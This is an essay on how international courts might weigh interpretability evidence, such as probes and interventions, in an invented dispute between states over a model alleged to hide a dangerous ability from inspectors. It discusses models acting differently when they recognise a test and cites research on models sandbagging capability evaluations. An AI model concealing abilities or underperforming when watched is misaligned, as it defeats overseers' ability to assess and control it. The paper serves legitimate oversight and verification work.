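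An adverse inference works best when it supplies one missing fact in an otherwise well-supported case. If A has shown that the model's answers changed when it seemed to recognise an inspection, and B then refuses to allow a specific intervention that could explain why, the judges can reasonably infer that the result would have hurt B's case. A refusal alone would be a poor basis for finding that a model conceals a dangerous ability, and could hardly meet a standard of fully conclusive proof. Even when an adverse inference decides the case, the other states do not learn from it what the model can do, and B may prefer to lose the case and keep the model closed.

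## What free weighing would do with evidence from inside a model

State A, State B and their treaty are invented, but their dispute would go through much the same steps as the real cases. Suppose the ICJ has jurisdiction and B has given A's analysts two weeks with the model on the company's premises. A alleges that B let the company deploy a model that conceals a dangerous ability from inspectors. A's evidence is the probe's positive result and an intervention. When the analysts forced the "inspection" pattern to zero, the model named a security flaw in the program it had told inspectors was fine. B relies on the company's engineers, who say the probe gives a positive result for anything that sounds like an exam question.

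### From the first filing to the judgment

A has to decide whether its analysts address the judges as counsel or as experts. The ICJ criticised the use of scientists as counsel in *Pulp Mills*, so A should call them as experts and file their written statements early enough for B to study them. B's choice is harder, because the people who know the model best work for the company that built it. *Pulp Mills* was about a river, and Argentina could take its own samples from the opposite bank. Here, the company's engineers decided how to train the model, so their evidence would be the best informed in the case and also the least independent. Walløe's testimony in *Whaling* was most useful where it went against the side that had called him, so the judges should still hear the engineers.

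A river also stays available for new measurements, whereas a company can replace a model overnight. Afroze (2026), comparing American and European law on forensic AI in *Governing Algorithmic Evidence*, warns that the version of a system that researchers validated may not be the one that produced the evidence. If the company retrained its model after the inspection, A's analysts may have studied a different model from the one the inspectors questioned. A should therefore ask the ICJ at the outset for an interim order requiring B to keep an exact copy of the original model.

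B's lawyers would then cross-examine A's analysts, and their best question would be how many probes the analysts trained before settling on this one. Suppose that each probe wrongly flags 5% of honest models, and that the analysts tried 20 probes and reported only one that gave a positive result. If the probes' errors are independent, the chance that at least one probe flags a given honest model is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so the reported result would prove very little.

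The lawyers could also argue that the model had information about the flaw but failed to use it. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect hazards in a model's internal representations and how well its output reflected them. A model can therefore hold the right information and give a false answer without concealing anything. A's intervention partly answers this argument, because if the model names the flaw once the "inspection" pattern is removed, it was evidently able to use the information. A would also need to show that removing unrelated patterns does not have the same effect.

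The judges may struggle to follow this exchange. In *Whaling*, the court could see for itself that a target of 50 whales fell short of the 131 that Japan's own researchers had calculated. An analyst's choice of how to switch off a connection rarely produces such a plain contradiction, but the company's test reports and emails might. A could therefore gain more from cross-examining B's witnesses about those documents than from defending its own account of the activations.

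If the experts still disagree, the Court can appoint its own. The WTO's Appellate Body held in the second *Hormones* dispute that a panel should not have taken advice from two scientists who had helped to write the evaluations at issue. By the same reasoning, the company's employees and the inventor of A's probe could not advise the ICJ. The employees have a greater interest in the outcome than the two scientists, who had evaluated the hormones but not made them.

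A researcher from a rival developer is a harder case, because the rival might gain if B's company lost but might also want to discourage courts from opening up models. Academics may depend on developers for money or access. The Court could look for a statistician instead, since many of the disputed points, such as selective reporting and shared errors, are statistical. A statistician would need help only with what is peculiar to language models.

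*Assessing Expert Evidence in the ICJ* also mentions the option of appointing assessors, who join the judges' deliberations but have no vote. An assessor could stop the judges from misreading a probe's score while they draft the judgment. But the parties would not hear the advice, and critics object to undisclosed experts for the same reason. The Court could reduce the problem by sending both sides a written summary of any technical advice and letting them reply.

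The judges must also decide what the evidence needs to show. They would probably avoid deciding which circuit produced the false answer, as they avoided deciding in *Whaling* whether Japan's programme was good science. If B's regulator had examined and approved the model, the judges could ask whether coherent reasoning and respectable evidence supported the approval, much as a WTO panel reviews a government's risk assessment. If nobody had examined the model, A would have to prove the concealment directly or argue that B had failed to check.

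A's evidence would help it more in defending a ban than in proving a claim. If A had banned B's model instead of suing, and B had challenged the ban under a treaty with the same test as the SPS Agreement, A would have needed only respectable science and coherent reasoning. A minority view could have been enough. As the claimant at the ICJ, A has to persuade the judges that its allegation is true.

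Under the WTO's test, a panel must also consider whether the evidence is legitimate science by the standards of its field. A toxicologist can tell a panel whether a mouse study had proper controls, but Lan and colleagues find no widely enforced standards for checking interpretability experiments. They do list some basic checks that few researchers would dispute. Analysts should repeat their method on a null baseline, such as a model with shuffled weights, and confirm that the finding disappears. They should also try new inputs and report the cases that contradict their finding. If A's probe still "detects" deception in a model with shuffled weights, the judges can ignore it. If the probe passes these checks, the judges know only that it avoids some known mistakes, and Lan and colleagues warn that a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

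Suppose next that B shows a real flaw in A's evidence, that A trained its probe only on models that researchers had instructed to lie. The sandeel tribunal could test whether the EU's main objection was material by trying a lower figure, which reduced the predicted benefit but did not remove it. Judges may not be able to do the same here, because an allegation of concealment is either true or false, and B may have no alternative error rate for them to try.

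In the sandeel case the claimant was attacking the model, so it lost the points on which data were missing. Here the claimant, A, relies on the probe, so doubts that nobody can resolve should count against A rather than against the party challenging the science. If the judges cannot tell how much the flaw matters, A has not proved that the probe works on this model.

B might also refuse some of the access A wants, such as permission to repeat the intervention on programs the Court has chosen. Under *Corfu Channel*, A could then rely more freely on indirect evidence. But B's ministers cannot see into the model the way Albania could see its strait from the shore, so a refusal would be better evidence of poor supervision than of concealment.

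The ICJ would probably decide such a case mainly on logs, company documents and points both sides accepted, and use the evidence from inside the model as corroboration. Anthropic used such evidence in a similar way in its own investigation. A could win if its other evidence was good, but would probably lose if it had only the probe and the intervention.

### What two positive findings would be worth

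Some invented error rates illustrate how much two findings might add. Suppose 200 of 4,000 models, or 5%, conceal an ability. A probe that detects 90% of concealing models flags 180 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 3,800, that adds 190 false alarms. Of the 370 flagged models, 180, or about 49%, conceal an ability. The positive result has raised the probability of concealment almost tenfold, but A would still narrowly fail to show that concealment was more likely than not.

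Now suppose that a second, independent finding appears in 50% of models that conceal an ability and 10% of honest ones, making it five times as common in concealing models. Among the models that the probe flagged, it appears in 90 concealing models and 19 honest ones. For a model with both findings, the probability of concealment is therefore 90 out of 109, or about 83%.

The probability is lower if the two methods share errors, perhaps because both react to questions that sound like exams. If the second finding appears in 30% rather than 10% of the honest models that the probe wrongly flagged, 57 honest models show both findings. The probability then falls to 90 out of 147, or about 61%.

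The result also depends on the starting probability. If only 1% of models conceal an ability, two independent findings raise the probability that a given model does to 48%. If 20% do, the same findings raise it to 96%. Nobody has counted the models that conceal abilities, so each side could defend a starting probability that suited its case.

International tribunals do not calculate this way, and they would have no reliable figures if they did. The judges could still ask A's experts how often the probe flags honest models, and whether the second method tends to wrongly flag the same ones. If the experts cannot answer, the judges should hesitate to treat two positive findings as much stronger evidence than one.

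### The Daubert factors and a stalled American rule

American federal judges ask similar questions before they let a jury hear an expert. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning sickness drug caused birth defects, the U.S. Supreme Court listed several factors for judging whether a scientific method is reliable. The table applies them to A's probe and A's account of the circuit.

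| *Daubert* factor | The probe | The circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Can people test the method, and have they? | Yes, on answers they know to be honest or deceptive | Partly, through interventions |
| Has it gone through peer review and publication? | Probes in general have, but this one has not | Circuit methods have, but reviewed studies have contradicted each other |
| What is its known or potential error rate? | Measurable, but only for answers like the test examples | No general rate |
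| Do standards control how analysts use it? | No enforced standard | No enforced standard |
| Do scientists in the field widely accept it? | As a sign that information is present, but not as proof of lying | Disputed |

No single factor decides the matter. The U.S. Supreme Court called the inquiry flexible and told judges to look at an expert's methods, not the conclusions. Once a method passes, the other side can still challenge the evidence through cross-examination and contrary evidence. According to Afroze, the justices extended the approach in 1999 to technical and other specialised knowledge, so it would apply to A's analysts even if they called themselves engineers. An American judge might well admit the probe as evidence of what information the model contains, but not let an expert testify that the model lied.

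The factors are less strict in practice than they sound. Afroze describes a 2021 appeal in which the court allowed evidence from STRmix, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples. The court did not require separate error rates for simple and complex samples, even though a good average can hide poor performance on complex ones. Some American judges had also applied the threshold in a way that came close to free weighing. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had treated the requirements for expert evidence as questions of weight. In 2023 the federal judiciary amended Rule 702, which contains those requirements, to say that the party offering an expert must show that the evidence more likely than not meets them.

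Furman, a federal judge, chairs the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal rules of evidence and has spent three years on AI. Rule 702 already applies when an expert relies on an AI system, but it does not clearly apply when someone offers the system's output without an expert. The committee therefore drafted Rule 707, which would hold such output to Rule 702's standards. It published a first version for comment in August 2025, and its *Meeting Agenda* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the Justice Department objected that Rule 702 was enough and that the problem was speculative.

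In May 2026 the committee narrowed the draft from "machine-generated" evidence to artificial intelligence, and added that a party should ordinarily provide an expert to explain the system. But it decided to study the draft further instead of publishing it again. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, a submission from an American civil litigation group, says that the committee scheduled an October symposium on whether it needed the rule. By early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

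Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes a different solution in an article whose abstract appears in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). The hearsay rule generally bars American witnesses from repeating in court what another person told them. Bellin would extend the rule to statements by AI systems, while keeping a way to admit some of them. The committee doubted that the existing rule would help. According to Furman, it reasoned that the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the original speaker, which nobody can do with an AI process. Tools that turn a model's activations into sentences raise the same problem. A's analysts could explain how such a tool works, but B's lawyers could not cross-examine it about a particular sentence.

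Rule 707 would not cover most of A's evidence even in an American court, because A has experts to present it. The committee's draft note is still a useful guide. Under it, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators and the other side have had access to it, and whether others can reproduce the output. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually find its reliability unproven. But a party can overcome this by showing how the system was trained and that its error rate is low. A probe might pass on that basis, because testers can count its mistakes even though nobody can explain each of its thousands of weights.

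### Should an international court exclude weak evidence?

The ICJ has no jury to protect, which removes the usual reason for a threshold. Its judges would also need an expert's help to apply the *Daubert* factors, so a threshold would not spare them the work they find hardest.

A fixed test could also exclude useful results from new methods. Suppose that A's intervention uses a technique that is a few months old, has no published error rate and is not generally accepted. The model names a flaw in line 40 of the program, and any competent programmer can check whether it is there. If it is, and the analysts did not supply the answer, the result is good evidence that the model can find such flaws, even if the technique is generally unreliable. It would be unreasonable for the judges to ignore this evidence, although it does not prove that the model was concealing the ability.

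States have their own reasons to resist exclusion. They choose whether to accept an international court's jurisdiction, and a government with unusual evidence may avoid a court that could exclude it. The Court would also find it awkward to exclude a state's main evidence early on, since this could amount to deciding the case before the hearing. Exclusion could also hurt a respondent such as B, which might want to use the model's activations to show that the model had honestly missed the flaw.

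But free weighing protects the parties only if judges explain how they weighed the evidence. If the ICJ dismissed a probe in a single sentence, as it did Argentina's claim about the algal bloom, neither state would know whether the judges had found the method unreliable, misunderstood it or thought it irrelevant. If the judges had to rule on admissibility, they would at least have to address the method itself.

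Judges may also be less able to discount bad evidence than defenders of free weighing assume. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court allowed a sentencing judge to consider a computer's prediction of reoffending, partly because the score had not determined the sentence. Afroze replies that people tend to adjust their later judgements towards a number they have seen, even when told not to. The absence of a jury does not remove this danger, because sentencing judges are themselves professionals. A statement that a probe is "97% confident" of deception could affect a judge who had decided to give it little weight.

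A threshold would make cases more predictable as well. If states knew that a court would reject a probe without a measured rate of false alarms, they would measure that rate before suing. Afroze would go further and exclude AI evidence whenever the system had not kept a log of how it processed the data. This would give developers a reason to build systems that keep such logs.

*Are International Judges Afraid of Science (2011)* points out that domestic trial courts, unlike the ICJ, can make fact-finding their main concern. This is as much a reason to doubt that the ICJ would apply an admissibility rule well as to doubt that it would weigh a probe well. Wrongly excluding a probe would do more damage than misweighing it, because the rest of the evidence could no longer correct the mistake.

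International courts should therefore keep free weighing. A threshold helps mostly by making the parties answer questions about testing, error rates and standards, and judges can require those answers without excluding any evidence. Two of the objections remain, though, because judges would still have to give reasons and would still see numbers that might influence them too much.

### Rules that stop short of exclusion

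A court could start by requiring each side to disclose every analysis its experts ran, including those that failed. B's lawyers would then have learned about the other 19 probes from A's filing, without having to rely on an honest answer at the hearing. For circuits, Mahale adds several disclosures, in addition to the filability criterion and its tolerance for disagreement. The party would cite a published source for each analytic choice, and report how many analyses it discarded because of that choice and whether the result changes within groups, such as circuits of equal size. It would also publish the program that turns circuits into statements. That program should not be a language model, because the language model's own variation would mix with the variation between circuits.

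According to Mahale, analysts can measure the weight of such evidence instead of assuming it. An international court could treat a conclusion that holds in 90% of defensible analyses as better evidence than one that holds in 40%. It would not have to use the tolerance as a cut-off.

A party could manipulate the share of analyses that support it by choosing which ones to count. Suppose five out of ten analyses support party A. If A adds 20 minor variations of those five, and they all give the same result, its support rises to 25 out of 30, or 83%. The parties should therefore agree on the list of analyses before running any of them, and an expert appointed by the Court could settle any disagreement.

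Judges who make both sides use the same method could easily standardise the wrong choice. In Mahale's experiment, the way of switching connections off, in combination with the comparison text, accounted for 79% of the variation in circuit size. Yet standardising the way of switching connections off reduced disagreement between the final statements only from 73% to 70%. The choice of performance measure had the greatest effect on the statements, although it had almost no effect on circuit size.

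Afroze proposes further disclosures for AI evidence in criminal trials. The party offering it would have to describe the system in plain language, break down its error rates, identify the exact version and list its known weaknesses. A named expert would sign for the result, accept responsibility for it and face cross-examination. Afroze would make these conditions of admissibility, but the ICJ could instead give less weight to evidence that did not meet them.

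Trade secrets are not a good reason to refuse all disclosure. Afroze cites *State v. Pickett* (2021), in which a New Jersey appeals court ordered the developer of TrueAllele to show its source code to the defence under a protective order. The ICJ could arrange something similar, but it could not punish a foreign government for a leak the way a national court can punish a lawyer.

Joint expert statements would help judges see what the dispute is about. English courts and many arbitral tribunals ask opposing experts to meet and write down what they agree on, what they do not, and why. A's and B's experts could probably agree on the activations, the probe's score and what the model said after the intervention. That would leave a narrower disagreement about whether the "inspection" pattern means inspection.

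The two experts could then design an experiment to settle their disagreement and write down their predictions in advance. A's expert might predict that forcing the pattern to zero will make the model name the flaw in at least eight of ten new programs, and B's expert that it will do so in no more than two. They should include some sound programs as a control. Judges need no training in interpretability to see whose prediction was right. An intermediate result, such as five out of ten, would leave the question open but show that both experts were too confident.

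The Court could also have neutral testers try A's methods on models whose secrets the testers know. Most of these models should be honest, so that the testers can measure the rate of false alarms, which AuditBench could not do. If A's probe flags none of 20 honest models, its true rate of false alarms might still be as high as 14%, since a probe with that rate would flag none of them about one time in 20. To show with the same confidence that the rate is no higher than 5%, the probe would have to flag none of 59 honest models.

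That would be expensive with models as large as the one in dispute. The testers could save money by making many altered copies of a single model, but copies are likely to produce similar mistakes, so 59 of them would be weaker evidence than 59 separate models. Planted abilities may also be easier to find than accidental ones, as in AuditBench. Passing the test could never fully prove that a probe is good, though the test could expose a bad one at fairly little expense.

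Finally, judges should publish the reasons for the weight they give. For the probe, the ICJ could state what it took the result to show, which error rate it relied on, whether it treated the intervention as independent, and whether A would have won without either. This would take a few paragraphs and would let other states see what evidence they need. Scientists could also point out mistakes that a court of first and last instance will rarely correct itself. If the Court's own experts disagreed, it should also publish the minority's view, as Konrad and colleagues recommend for evaluations of AI systems.

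Disclosure and reasons are the most urgent of these measures, because they take little effort and the ICJ could require them under its existing powers. Joint experiments and tests on known models would produce better evidence, but they depend on access that B might refuse.

### Verifying a system without explaining it

Konrad and colleagues question whether anyone should have to explain a model's internals before allowing its use. They wrote in May 2026 about decisions in fields such as health care, credit and criminal justice, not about disputes between states. They argue that nobody demands a theory of a surgeon's brain before letting her operate. Hospitals and regulators rely instead on examinations, supervised practice, records of outcomes, liability and the power to withdraw her licence.

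Under a proposal called calibrated verification, an AI system would be authorised for one specific use, because a model that does well at one task may fail at a similar one. Outsiders would have to be able to check its performance, and someone would have to monitor it after release. A named organisation would be responsible for it, people it affected could challenge its decisions, and the authorities could withdraw permission. A system that lacked any one of these six safeguards would not qualify, however well it did on the other five. Evidence from inside the model would still count, alongside tests of behaviour, independent review, and the views of experts and the people affected.

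A treaty built on this idea would suit international judges better than a ban on concealment. It could require B to arrange independent tests, monitor the model and keep the power to withdraw it. A could then prove a breach from permits, reports and dates, without anyone having to decide whether a pattern in the activations meant "inspection". Evidence of this kind showed the ICJ that Costa Rica had built its border road without first assessing the environmental impact.

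But tests of behaviour work worst on the models that such a treaty would most need to catch. Konrad and colleagues acknowledge this. They cite a study in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished tests from real use with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. They also cite research showing that developers can train or prompt models to deliberately do badly on tests for dangerous abilities. B could therefore have every safeguard in place and still approve a model that concealed what it could do.

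The treaty could deal with this by requiring B's testers to look inside the model as well, and to follow up anything suspicious. A court would then ask whether B ran those tests and how it responded to the results. If a probe flagged the model and B approved it without investigating further, B could lose even if neither side's experts could say for certain what the probe had found.
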